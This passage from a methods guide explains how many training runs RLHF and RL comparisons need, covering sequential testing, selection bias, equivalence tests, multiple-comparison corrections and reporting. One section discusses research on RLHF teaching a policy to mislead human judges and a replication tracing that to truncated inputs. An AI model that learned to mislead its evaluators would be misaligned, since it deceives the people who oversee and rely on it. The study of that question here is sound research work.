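This becomes worse the more often a team looks. The table assumes evenly spaced looks and a known σ. Its last column gives the stricter threshold that keeps the overall rate at 5%, using Stuart Pocock's 1977 method.

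| Planned looks | False alarms if p < 0.05 counts each time | p-value required at each look |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 0.050 |
| 2 | 8.3% | 0.029 |
| 3 | 10.7% | 0.022 |
| 5 | 14.2% | 0.016 |
| 10 | 19.3% | 0.011 |

Suppose the team decides in advance to test after five runs per method and, if the result isn't significant, again after ten, requiring p < 0.029 each time (Pocock's threshold for two tests). If B's true advantage is 2 points and σ is known to be 1.58, the experiment stops after the first test 43% of the time and uses 7.9 runs per method on average instead of ten. Its power is about 77%, compared with 81% for a single test after ten runs. If σ must be estimated from the runs, Pocock's threshold is only approximate. Splitting the 5% false-positive rate equally between the two tests, so that each requires p < 0.025, is slightly conservative but remains valid as long as each test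 is valid.

The team can also stop early if B looks unlikely to win. This doesn't raise the false-alarm rate, since it only removes chances to announce a winner, but it lowers power if the team stops too readily.

Stopping early is a good way to choose between methods, but it tends to exaggerate the gap between them, because an experiment stops early only when the measured gap is large. In the example, the standard error at the first look is 1.0 point, so the experiment stops there only if the measured gap is at least about 2.2 points. Among experiments that stop there with B ahead, the measured gap averages 2.9 points, although the true gap is 2.

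### Lowering σ itself

The numbers behind Verma's figures for 4-bit training don't seem to measure variation between training runs. The large reduction in runs that those figures imply from lowering σ, from 56 per arm to about seven in one case, may therefore not hold.

An appendix gives the matching results for a 32-billion-parameter model on 30 AIME problems. Over four seeds, the standard deviation is 2.9 points for the 4-bit version and 8.5 points for the 16-bit version. With a target gap of 4.5 points, the formula for the number of runs gives about seven for the 4-bit version and 56 for the 16-bit version. The same appendix lists standard deviations of 3.2 and 4.1 points for two base models without reinforcement learning. Their scores can vary only because of the sampling seed, so the trained models' four seeds are almost certainly sampling seeds too, with one training run per format.

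The comparison is also weak evidence about sampling noise, because two equally noisy models with four seeds each would show a ratio at least this large about 11% of the time. The claim that training in 4 bits reduces the number of training runs needed is unsupported, so using 4 bits is not a reason to plan seven runs instead of 56.

The GPT-2 experiment by Banerjee and colleagues is much better evidence that σ can change. If the scores are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the ratio of ordinary PPO's standard deviation to cautious PPO's is about 2.0 to 3.2. But cautious PPO is a different training method, so a team that uses it in both arms to save runs can only draw conclusions about cautious PPO.

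Lowering σ helps only if the true gap between the methods, Δ, shrinks proportionally less. A stronger KL penalty, for example, keeps every policy closer to the starting model, which may make runs more alike but also shrinks the gap. If σ falls from 2 points to 1 while Δ falls from 3 points to 1.5, the ratio σ/Δ is unchanged and the team needs as many runs as before.

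## When a single run is enough and when it misleads

The ratio of the true gap to σ also determines how often a team that trains each method once will pick the worse one. Some teams have good reasons to train only once, and whether that is a mistake depends on how they use the result.

### How often one run picks the wrong winner

Suppose B is better than A by Δ, and single runs of both methods are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The measured gap then has an average of Δ and a standard deviation of σ√2. The team picks the wrong method if the measured gap falls below zero, which happens with probability

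P(wrong winner) = Φ(−Δ/(σ√2))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. If the two methods have different spreads, √(σ_A² + σ_B²) replaces σ√2.

| True gap | One run each | Three runs each | Five runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 36% | 27% | 21% |
| σ | 24% | 11% | 6% |
| 2σ | 8% | 0.7% | 0.08% |
| 3σ | 1.7% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

If B's true advantage is two points and σ is 1.58, single runs put A ahead about 19% of the time.

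A single run is most likely to pick the wrong method when the two are nearly equal, and then the loss in score is small. The average loss from choosing the method with the higher single score is the true gap Δ times the probability of choosing wrongly. This loss never exceeds 0.24σ, which is less than 0.4 points when σ is 1.58. A team that only has to choose between two equally expensive methods may reasonably decide that more runs aren't worth the money.

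*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* gives typical ratios for preference training. The next table shows five of its DPO variants on GSM8K, and the last column applies the formula to the measured leads.

| Variant | Lead over DPO (points) | Lead as a multiple of σ | Chance that single runs reverse the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 4.1 | 2.5 | 4% |
| DPOP | 3.9 | 1.9 | 9% |
| IPO | 2.6 | 1.5 | 14% |
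| CPO | 1.7 | 0.85 | 27% |
| RobustDPO | 1.1 | 0.51 | 36% |

The true chances are probably higher, because these leads are among the largest of 19 variants and luck has probably inflated them. Even with five seeds, no lead is significant after correcting for 19 comparisons. ORPO comes closest, with a p-value of 0.013 against a threshold of 0.0026.

The formula assumes normally distributed scores, so it can fail badly when some runs collapse. *When Does Closed-Loop Curriculum Adaptation Help GRPO?* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a number puzzle with checkable answers. Plain GRPO solved 43% to 47% of the puzzles with two seeds and 7.7% with the other two. A team that ran it once would have concluded that GRPO either solves almost half the puzzles or hardly works.

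### The case for training each method once

Researchers usually settle for a single run because repeating it takes so much computing time. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, put five runs on each of some 50 Atari games at more than 1,000 days of GPU time. RLHF on long texts is also slow to run. Each PPO run by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, took about three days on eight A100 processors, so five runs each of two methods would have occupied them for about a month.

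The result of a single run is just as uncertain when repeating the run is too expensive. A team that can afford only one large run per method can still estimate σ on a smaller model and check whether the gap between methods is clearly larger than that estimate, with a wide margin because σ may differ at the larger scale.

A single training run is enough when the claim is only about the model it produced. For example, when a company releases one set of weights, its users never encounter the models that other seeds would have produced, so the company can report the released model's score from one run. If it credits that score to its training method, one run is no longer enough.

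One run can also show that something is possible. If a policy learns to deceive its judges in a single run, and the experiment has no serious error, then the training setup can produce such a policy. Estimating how often it does so takes more runs.

Breadth may also be more valuable than repetition. Suppose the gap between two methods varies across base models and datasets with a standard deviation of τ. A team trains n pairs of runs in each of m settings, where a setting is one combination of base model and dataset. The average gap then has a variance of

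τ²/m + 2σ²/(mn)

With a fixed total of mn pairs, the second term stays the same, and the first is smallest when each pair is run in a different setting. For τ = 1.5 and σ = 1.58, twelve pairs in one setting give a standard error of 1.63 points. Four pairs in each of three settings give 1.08, and one pair in each of twelve settings gives 0.78.

Single runs across many settings are the best use of the budget for a general claim that one method beats another, if a new setting costs no more than a repeat. If a team compares the two methods once in each of twelve settings, the variation among the twelve score gaps supplies the error bar. But the team can't say much about any one setting. Testing one policy on twelve benchmarks doesn't count as twelve settings, because all twelve scores depend on the same training run.

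#### Large effects

A large enough effect will show up in any single run. The individual scores from Yu and colleagues vary little, as their averages suggested. SPICE scored 69.2%, 68.0% and 68.8%, and the outcome-only method scored 48.0%, 46.8% and 48.8%, so any pair of runs, one from each method, would have ranked the two correctly. The 5-point gap on tasks from new sources is also statistically significant, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point for each method and a p-value of about 0.004.

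A single run can be enough to detect even a small effect if the effect is large compared with σ. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) compared GRPO with a proposed alternative, VEPO, on six mathematics benchmarks. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, VEPO's average lead was 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points over three paired seeds. Each method had a standard deviation of about half a point, so with one independent run of each, GRPO would come out ahead only about 0.2% of the time.

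But a large measured gap doesn't always mean a large effect. *RE-0* (2026) trained models that control a robot by writing code. On a task called spill, the starting model succeeded in 34 of 50 attempts and the trained model in all 50. A test on those attempts alone gives a p-value below 0.0001. Retraining with two more seeds gave 33 successes each time, so the apparent gain of 32 points came from one lucky run. On three other tasks, where the starting model nearly always failed, every retrained model did far better.

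A lucky run can also rank two methods correctly but greatly exaggerate the gap between them. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) compared the Sign method with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, on GSM8K. With seed 42, Sign led by 11.4 points (93.6% to 82.2%). With the next four seeds, it led by only 0.9 to 3.7 points. On MATH-500, a harder test, Sign's average was 3 points lower than Dr. GRPO's.

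#### Leaving replication to others

If several groups repeat an experiment, no single team needs many runs, provided the groups publish every result and someone combines them. Two single-run experiments are hard to interpret separately. When the true gap between the methods equals σ, the experiments will have different winners 36% of the time, even if both teams do everything correctly. A group that reuses the original code will also reproduce its bugs.

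### Why published wins exaggerate the gap

Suppose teams publish a new method only if its single run beats the baseline's. The unlucky runs then disappear from the record, and the average published gap is

Δ + σ√2 · φ(z)/Φ(z), where z = Δ/(σ√2)

and φ is the height of the normal curve at z. If the true gap is σ, the published gap averages 1.6σ. If the true gap is half of σ, the published gap averages 1.3σ, or 2.7 times the truth. If a method has no effect at all, half of the teams that try it will see a gain, which will average 1.1σ. More runs help considerably. With five per method and a true gap of σ, the published gap averages 1.08σ.

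Requiring statistical significance without adding runs would make the exaggeration worse. With one run per method, a known σ and a true gap of σ, only about one comparison in ten would reach p < 0.05 with the better method ahead, and the measured gap in those comparisons would average 3.4σ. Publishing failed experiments too removes this bias, whatever the number of runs. Verma describes the field's published record as "the small fraction of runs that worked". NeurIPS (2026), a leading machine-learning conference, now lists "Negative Results" among its types of contribution.

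Selection can also happen within a project. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compared Cue-GRPO with ordinary GRPO on problems from the AIME mathematics competition. The table shows Cue-GRPO's lead in the share of problems solved in one attempt and the share solved at least once in 256 attempts.

| Training seed | Lead with one attempt (points) | Lead with 256 attempts (points) |
|---|---|---|
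| 42 (main experiment) | +1.0 | +4.4 |
| 7 | −0.1 | +3.4 |
| 123 | −0.5 | +2.3 |

The main experiment's seed gives the most favourable result in both columns. Each of the three seeds has a one-in-three chance of doing so in a given column, so this case alone doesn't show bias. But the main experiment alone would have suggested that Cue-GRPO improves single answers, which the other two seeds don't support. The gain with 256 attempts appears with all three seeds.

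### Published reasoning models, tested again

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert and colleagues re-evaluated published models on six mathematics benchmarks. They used the same software and type of processor throughout, with ten sampling seeds for each of the three small benchmarks and three for each of the others. The table shows some of the models that other groups trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B using reinforcement learning. The values after ± are standard deviations across seeds.

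| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 84.9 ± 0.3 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 | 85.1 ± 0.8 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 | 86.6 ± 1.9 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 | 87.9 ± 1.2 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 87.8 ± 1.0 |

The developers of the Open-RS models reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks. Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant gain for these models and concluded that only DeepScaleR improved robustly. Reinforcement learning did more for models without earlier training on reasoning. Oat-Zero, for example, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64.3% to 79.4% on MATH-500, but Qwen's instruction-tuned version scored 82.9%.

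The conclusion about Open-RS is convincing, but the overall verdict is slightly too harsh. A chart compares the models' average scores with the spread of single evaluations of the starting model, but an average of ten evaluations has a standard error only about a third as large as that spread. STILL-3's 6.0-point lead on AIME 2024 is 2.6 standard errors (p = 0.02), although it wouldn't be significant after correction for six benchmarks. FastCuRL's gains look nearly as solid as DeepScaleR's.

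These claims are about individual checkpoints, because each method has only one trained model. Some later experiments repeated the training. VEPO consistently outperformed GRPO, and *DAGent* (2026) trained research agents with three seeds and found standard deviations below 1.6 points for its own two versions. Their ranking did not change between seeds on any of three benchmarks. These experiments show that some differences between reinforcement learning methods are repeatable, but they aren't evidence for the gains that Hochlehnert and colleagues failed to find.

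Hardware can also create an apparent gain. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran one model on five computing clusters and found differences of up to 8 points on AIME 2024, even after averaging over seeds. A team that compares its own score with a published baseline may be measuring a difference in hardware, so it needs to evaluate both models itself.

### Random and active selection over three seeds

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) repeats the training itself, in a setting close to RLHF. It studies online DPO, where the policy keeps generating new responses and a judge labels pairs of them during training. The paper compares choosing pairs at random with active selection, which chooses prompts on which the policy is uncertain and then pairs with a large difference in implied reward. It reports runs of both methods with three seeds in 27 combinations of policy, judge and task.

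Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations, and active selection took about 20 times as long per cycle. The table shows three combinations from the harmlessness task, with win rates against the starting policy. The last column is again calculated as if the measured averages and spreads were exact.

| Policy and judge | Random (%) | Active (%) | Chance that single runs reverse the order |
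|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, GPT-5-mini | 85.1 ± 1.2 | 66.4 ± 1.0 | almost zero |
| Gemma-2B, Beaver | 54.9 ± 19.9 | 75.9 ± 20.2 | 23% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Skywork | 60.9 ± 3.2 | 61.5 ± 1.7 | 43% |

One run would have been enough for the first combination, but three are too few for the last, which has a detectable margin of about 8 points. Its similar averages therefore don't show that the two methods are equal. Together, the 27 combinations are good evidence that this form of active selection offers no consistent advantage, but Oh and colleagues tested only this form, on models of up to 7 billion parameters.

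Active selection may prevent collapses. With Gemma-2B and the Beaver judge, random selection changed accuracy on general benchmarks by −9.6 ± 15.9 points, while active selection left it almost unchanged. The random-selection result is consistent with one run that lost about 28 points and two that lost almost nothing. In that case, a single run would have had a two-in-three chance of missing the problem.

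Similar spreads appear in six combinations for random selection and three for active selection, which suggests roughly six collapses in 81 runs with random selection and three in 81 with active selection. That difference could easily be chance, so the evidence that active selection prevents collapses is weak. Each combination has only three seeds, so the pattern is visible only across the whole experiment.

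### A fault that every run repeats

More seeds can't reveal an error that affects every run in the same way. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied whether RLHF makes models better at convincing people that wrong answers are right. In one experiment, a policy answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer. PPO made the arguments more persuasive without making the answers more accurate.

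Chandna and colleagues reproduced this result with the original code, then noticed that their trained policies gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. The pattern persisted across several runs, and they traced it to the inputs. The code cut the stories so short that, according to GPT-4o, more than 86% no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward model's input didn't include the story at all.

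Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 and asked the policy to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during PPO, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. The reversal is large, but it apparently comes from a single run, and they didn't repeat the tests with human judges or correct the other experiments.

Their explanation also goes further than their evidence. They attribute the misleading behaviour in this experiment entirely to the missing information. But when they kept the new model and prompts and cut the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance and the original pattern, in which reward rose as accuracy fell, did not return. Missing information therefore explains why the policy didn't learn to answer correctly, but changing the model or prompts was enough to remove the misleading behaviour.

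Chandna and colleagues also published a reply from the original team, which stands by its claim. The team says it deliberately limited the reward model's information to imitate people who have no time to check a long text, and that it never rewarded or prompted deception. It also says that common RLHF software shortens inputs and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. This is a reasonable defence of withholding the story from the reward model. It is less convincing for the policy, which usually had no way to find the right answer. Chandna and colleagues also say the original paper doesn't mention these limits. The experiment shows what can happen under such conditions, which is a narrower claim than one about standard RLHF.

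Repeating the original experiment ten times would have produced a small standard deviation and more confidence in the wrong explanation. Reading a sample of the policy's answers from one run and counting how often it chose each letter would have exposed the problem. A team that can either check its inputs and outputs carefully or run another seed, but not both, should choose the check.

### The earlier dispute in deep reinforcement learning

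Researchers who train agents for games and simulated robots had the same argument several years earlier. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained one algorithm ten times on a simulated running task, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five, and the groups' learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016). This was only one of 126 possible splits, so it shows that such a difference can occur but not how often.

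They also compared three implementations of the same algorithm with the same network size, which averaged 1,939, 834 and 205 points on that task over five runs each. The standard errors were between 140 and 317, so the differences come mostly from the code. According to Colas and colleagues, every paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer, and some reported the average of only their best runs.

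Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then repeatedly drew small groups of these runs to see what a typical paper might have reported. The median score across games varied so much between groups that they estimated 50 to 100 runs were needed, more than most projects can manage. Some published rankings also depended on scoring rules. For example, the algorithm CURL had appeared better than DER partly because CURL's developers reported the best score during training instead of the final one.

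"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" proposes a compromise: keep the three to ten runs that are feasible for most teams, and report bootstrap intervals. With only three runs, these intervals are too narrow. The paper also recommends the interquartile mean, which pools the scores from all games and runs, drops the top and bottom quarters and averages the rest. It needs fewer runs than the median, but it can hide occasional collapses.

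The figure of 50 to 100 runs doesn't carry over to RLHF, where policies start from a capable pretrained model and σ is sometimes less than a point. The general lesson still applies, because RLHF teams face the same choice between a few runs with intervals that reflect the uncertainty and single scores that look exact. The problem also persists in simulated control, where Tomilin and colleagues found in 2026 that three seeds still weren't enough to rank their methods.

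### What conferences ask for

The dispute influenced conference rules. Joelle Pineau, who co-wrote the paper by Henderson and colleagues, wrote a *Machine Learning Paper Reproducibility Checklist* that includes the exact number of training and evaluation runs and a measure of variation. NeurIPS (2021) drew on a reproducibility checklist for its own list of questions to authors, and ACL Rolling Review's *Responsible NLP Research checklist* is largely based on the NeurIPS list.

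A paper that reports only single runs can satisfy NeurIPS's rules. In its 2026 template, NeurIPS asks whether a paper reports suitable error bars or other information about statistical significance, at least for the experiments behind its main claims. Authors may answer "No" if they give a good reason, such as that error bars would take too much computation. NeurIPS (2022) had the same exemption. Authors who do report error bars should say which source of variation they cover, how they were calculated, and whether they show standard deviations or standard errors.

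Recht (2025), in *standard error of what now*, considers the one-line question of 2021 reasonable, because some training methods give stable results and others vary wildly, but objects to the statistical requirements that followed. The objection has some merit, because an error bar can satisfy a checklist while measuring the wrong source of variation, such as differences among sampled answers from a single trained model.

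Recent answers to the checklist vary in usefulness, and a "no" with details can tell a reader more than a "yes" based on an unexplained average over seeds. *Adaptive Batch-Wise Sample Scheduling for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) answers yes because its results average ten random seeds, but the answer doesn't specify whether these are training seeds. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) cites several seeds for its neural network experiment. *Train at Moving Edge* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning with checkable answers, answers no because of the cost of training. It adds that two of its experiments use one run per method and that its averages over four responses are not averages over training runs.

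### When one run is enough

One run per method is enough in any of these cases:

- The claim concerns a particular trained model, and the test covers enough prompts and sampled answers.
- The claim is only that a result is possible, and someone has checked the data, code and outputs for errors that could have produced it.
- The team has a reliable σ for both methods on the same metric, including failed runs, and the measured gap is at least 2.8σ. For reward models with a σ of 0.7 points, that means about 2 points.
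- The runs cover many base models or datasets, and the claim concerns the average gap across them.
- The team only needs to choose a method, or a shortlist for further testing, and can accept an average loss of up to 0.24σ when choosing between two.

A claim that a method is stable, or that its training rarely fails, always needs repeated runs.

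## Reporting the result and its detectable margin

Readers need to know which claim the runs support and how large a difference the experiment could have missed, whether a team trains each method once or ten times. Most of this fits in one paragraph and a short table.

### The minimum report

| Item | What to give |
|---|---|
| Claim | Whether it concerns two trained models, two recipes or a method in general |
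| Repetition | The number of runs per arm, and which training stages each run repeated |
| Scores | Every run's score, not just the averages |
| Difference | The mean difference, its 95% interval and the name of the test |
| Detectable margin | The margin, the planned number of runs, and the value and source of σ |
| Prompts | The number of test prompts, the number of answers to each, and the judge |
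| Checkpoints | The rule for choosing a checkpoint from each run, and the data behind the choice |
| Failed runs | The number in each arm, their scores and the definition of failure |
| Compute | The total for all arms, including tuning, abandoned runs and evaluation |

Individual scores take up little space, and they let readers redo the analysis and check, for example, whether one collapsed run produced the whole gap.

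A report should list failed runs because σ looks too small without them. *ZAPS-DA* (Shamass, 2026) describes a way to smooth the jerky steering of simulated cars. A main network learns to drive by reinforcement learning, and a second network learns to copy a smoothed version of its actions. The second network never influences the first, so five experiments that varied only the second network's training were also five repeated runs of the main network. The main network's average rewards were 307, 259, 284, 307 and 199. Their standard deviation is 45, but it falls to 23 without the last run, which Shamass describes as a training failure. A team that planned with the lower figure would train only about a quarter of the runs it needed. Shamass lists the failed run's score, so readers can calculate both figures.

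Abandoned arms and failed predictions belong in the report too. *What Outcome RL Buys* lists two trained arms that stopped after 4 and 11 updates, while the control ran for 60. It also reports a registered prediction that reinforcement learning would raise accuracy by less than 3 points on problems that models could finish both before and after training. The prediction held for physics and mathematics combined, where the average rise was 1.7 points, but failed for physics alone, where it was 4.2.

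The total compute shows how much searching produced a result. Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models, and their summary table shows the best 18. Counting only those 18 would leave out 85% of the training runs.

### How to read the margin

The detectable margin describes the experiment rather than its result, so a measured difference smaller than the margin can still be significant. The margin is 2.8 standard errors, but a measured difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, about 70% of the margin. With a margin of 3 points, a measured gap of 2.3 points would be significant. The test would also miss a true gap of 3 points one time in five.

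A non-significant result in this experiment would not rule out a true gap of 1 or 2 points. A true gap of 1.5 points, half the detectable margin, would reach significance only about 29% of the time, so the most likely result would be "not significant", just as it would be with no gap.

The team should calculate the detectable margin from the planned number of runs and the σ used for planning. If a run is lost to a technical fault, they should recalculate the margin with the remaining runs. Estimating σ from the final runs makes the margin depend on chance. With three runs per arm and a true σ of 0.8 points, the correct margin is 2.5 points, but a margin based on the spread of those six runs could easily be anywhere from 0.9 to 4.1 points. The confidence interval already reflects the observed spread.

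Calculating power from the measured gap adds no information beyond the p-value. For example, a result with p = 0.05 always has an "observed power" of about 50%.

*What Outcome RL Buys* has an estimated detectable margin of about 3 points. In one arm, the model received hints during training about how to set up physics problems. It later scored 0.9 and 1.9 points higher than the two control runs on problems without hints. Both leads are below the margin, so the experiment did not show a benefit, though it could have missed a small one.

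The two control runs differ by about 1 point, which suggests a σ of 0.7, and the choice of test problems adds a standard error of about 1.2 points. For a comparison of one run with one other run, these figures give a margin above 3 points:

2.8 × √(2 × 0.7² + 1.2²) ≈ 4.4 points

In another arm, the model learned to write out the setup before solving the problem. The two versions of this arm scored 2.1 to 3.6 points below the control runs. The intervals exclude zero, but they account only for the choice of problems, so variation between training runs could explain much of the deficit.

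### A significant result below the margin

Shamass compared the smoothed network with the main one over 150 matched driving episodes. On average, the smoothed network earned 17.8 fewer units of reward than the main network, which averaged 284. The paired differences had a standard deviation of 105.1, so the standard error was 105.1/√150 = 8.58. This put the threshold for significance at 17.0 units and the detectable margin at 24.2. The difference is just significant (p = 0.040), but Shamass calls it fragile because it is smaller than the detectable margin.

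A p-value can be valid even when the difference is below the detectable margin, but this one warrants caution for other reasons. Shamass tested 13 measures, and the reward difference is not significant after correcting for all 13. When power is low, results that only just reach significance also tend to exaggerate the true effect. The 150 episodes all test the same two trained networks, so they support only a claim about those two checkpoints.

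Shamass also describes the loss as near-negligible, but these episodes can't establish that, because the 95% interval for the loss runs from 0.8 to 34.8 units, or 0.3% to 12% of the main network's reward. A separate comparison with three training seeds gives better evidence that the loss is small. Across seeds, ordinary training averaged 252 units (standard deviation 4) and the smoothed networks averaged 251 (standard deviation 1).

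In that comparison, the smoothed networks crashed more often with every seed, by 9.3, 3.3 and 2.7 percentage points. Treating all the episodes as independent gives a p-value of 0.013, while treating the three seeds as the units gives 0.137. With differences this variable, a test on three pairs of runs would reliably detect only increases of about 12 points or more, so the seed-level result is not evidence that smoothing is safe. Shamass treats the increase as real, which is sensible, particularly because heavier smoothing of the throttle and brakes raised the crash rate to 39% in another experiment.

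### Showing that a difference is small

A team needs an equivalence test to claim that two methods perform about equally well. A non-significant difference isn't enough, because any sufficiently noisy experiment would produce one. The usual procedure consists of two one-sided tests:

1. Before training, choose X, the largest difference that would not matter in practice.
2. Test whether the true difference is greater than −X, using a one-sided 5% test.
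3. Test whether it is less than +X in the same way.
4. Claim "no difference larger than X" only if both tests are significant.

This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −X and +X. With five runs each, the 90% interval for the difference between methods A and B is 0.1 to 3.9 points. If the team had chosen a limit of 4 points in advance, it could claim that the methods differ by no more than that, but it could not make the same claim for 3 points.

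Lin used equivalence tests in the video experiment. On the full set of 900 questions, one frame-selection method scored 1.2 points higher than evenly spaced frames (95% interval −1.7 to 4.1), and a second scored 1.9 points higher (−1.2 to 5.0). Both were equivalent to even spacing within ±5 points. The second method passes because its 90% interval ends at about 4.5.

Lin calls the result "a bounded effect, not merely an absent one" and adds that it doesn't exclude a gain of a few points. The qualification matters because a limit of ±5 points rules out very few of the 1-to-5-point gains typical of this field.

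Showing that two methods differ by no more than X takes slightly more runs than detecting a difference of X. If the methods are exactly equal, an equivalence test has 80% power when X is about 2.9 standard errors. With σ = 1.58, a team would then need 12 runs per method to show that the difference is no larger than two points, and 11 to detect a two-point difference. If the true difference were one point, the team would need about 32 runs per method to show that it is no larger than two.

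### Best runs and best checkpoints

The best of several runs is usually better than the method's average. The table shows by how much when scores are normally distributed.

| Runs | Average lead of the best run over the mean | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.58 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.85σ | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 1.16σ | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 1.1 | 2.4 |

If a team reports the best of five runs for its new method and a single run for the baseline, the new method will appear 1.16σ better on average even when the two are equal. Reporting the best of five for both removes this bias only if their scores vary equally between runs. If the new method has the same average but twice the spread, its best run will still lead by 1.16σ on average.

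The best run's score can show what a recipe can reach after a search. Malik and colleagues report scores for nine settings of learning rate and number of epochs, all for one combination of base model and training data. The best setting scored 63.5, the average was 57.9, and the worst scored 49.8. Most of this range probably comes from the settings, so a team that copies the best one can expect a real improvement. It should still expect slightly less than 63.5, because luck affects which setting scores highest.

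Trying more settings for one model than for another can also distort a comparison. Malik and colleagues ran most of their early searches on one 8-billion-parameter model and trained the 70-billion-parameter versions only with selected settings. The small models had more chances to get a high score, which may make the advantage of size look smaller than it is.

The best-checkpoint scores from Malik and colleagues' PPO experiments have a similar problem. The policies trained with nine good reward models scored from 59.5 to 60.7, and the researchers point out that the best one outperforms the comparable DPO policy, which scored 60.3. But the nine scores average 60.1 with a standard deviation of 0.39, so the best of nine should be about 0.6 points above the average by luck alone. These figures therefore don't show that PPO is better than DPO.

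They also can't rank the nine reward models. Two pairs of reward models with matching settings led to policies that differed by 0.8 and 1.3 points, about as much as the full range across the policies from all nine.

Teams can avoid this bias by always using the final checkpoint or by choosing checkpoints on separate validation data. For the three-seed comparison, Shamass selected checkpoints the same way for every method, by finding peaks in the reward curve and checking them on 25 validation episodes. This rule used no measure of smoothness, so checkpoint selection did not directly favour smoother networks.

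The best run is a particularly poor summary when most runs achieve little. In the random-reward experiment by Mao and colleagues, one run produced nearly all of the later checkpoint's gain. They define a model's "reachability" as the highest *average* performance that the permitted kinds of training can produce. Their main chart doesn't measure that average, because it shows the best result across seeds.

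The interval for a winner should come only from the fresh seeds used to confirm it. If the winner was the best of five equally good candidates, its fresh score will be lower than its selection score by 1.16σ on average. A drop of that size doesn't mean the new runs went wrong. The report should include both scores and the number of candidates.

Developing a method on test prompts can also make them unfit for testing it. Lin initially found a gain of 4.7 points over three sets of 200 questions, with a p-value of 0.0017. One of the sets had guided the design of the method. Without that set, the gain was 1.6 points and the p-value was 0.24.

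### Correcting for many comparisons

If a team compares four equally good reward models with a baseline, it has up to a 20% chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level. The simplest remedy, Bonferroni's correction, divides 0.05 by the number of comparisons. Holm's correction gives the same protection and detects more real differences:

1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on up to 0.05/1.
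3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold. Only the results before it are significant.

Suppose the four reward models have p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.030 and 0.200. Holm's thresholds are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so the first two results are significant and the procedure stops at 0.030. Bonferroni's correction uses 0.0125 for every comparison, so only the first result would be significant. Holm's method remains valid when the comparisons are correlated, as they are when several arms share one baseline.

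In Shamass's driving experiment, eight of the 13 measures had p-values below 0.0001. The reward difference had the next smallest p-value, 0.040. Holm's method would compare it with a threshold of 0.05/5 = 0.01, so the difference would still not be significant.

The count of comparisons should include every arm that could have supported the claim, even those the team abandoned after seeing their scores. The detectable margin must also allow for the correction for multiple comparisons. With three comparisons, the first threshold is 0.05/3 = 0.0167, which raises the multiplier from 2.8 to about 3.2 when σ is known.

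### Six policy runs, from scores to paragraph

Suppose a team has two finished reward models, Old and New, and can afford six PPO runs. Switching to New would be worthwhile if it improved the policy by at least two points. Ten earlier PPO runs on the same benchmark had a standard deviation of 0.8 points. With three runs per reward model, the detectable margin is 3.07 × 0.8 = 2.5 points, so the team knows before training that it could miss a two-point improvement.

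The team uses six different training seeds and plans an unpaired t-test. It tests each final policy on the same 2,000 prompts, always taking the most probable next token. These are the invented results:

| Run | Old (%) | New (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.2 | 63.0 |
| 2 | 62.5 | 62.3 |
| 3 | 61.7 | 64.0 |
| Mean | 61.8 | 63.1 |
| Variance | 0.43 | 0.73 |

The average variance is 0.58, so the estimated run-to-run standard deviation is 0.76 points. The standard error of the 1.3-point difference is 0.76 × √(2/3) = 0.62, and

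t = 1.3/0.62 = 2.1

With four degrees of freedom, the p-value is 0.10. The 95% interval is 1.3 ± 2.78 × 0.62, or −0.4 to 3.0 points. The 90% interval extends from about zero to 2.6, so the team can't claim that the difference is smaller than two points either.

If the team treated the earlier σ of 0.8 as exact, the p-value would be 0.047, but the team planned a t-test and has to keep to it.

If the team had trained only the first policy with each reward model, it might have written:

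> Our new reward model improves PPO training. The policy trained with it solves 63.0% of 2,000 benchmark prompts, compared with 61.2% for the policy trained with the old one. The 1.8-point gain is statistically significant (McNemar's test, p = 0.04).

The p-value can be correct. If only New's policy solved 168 of the prompts and only Old's policy solved 132, McNemar's test gives z = 36/√300 = 2.08. But the test compares two policies, while the opening sentence makes a claim about the reward models. With all six runs, the team can write:

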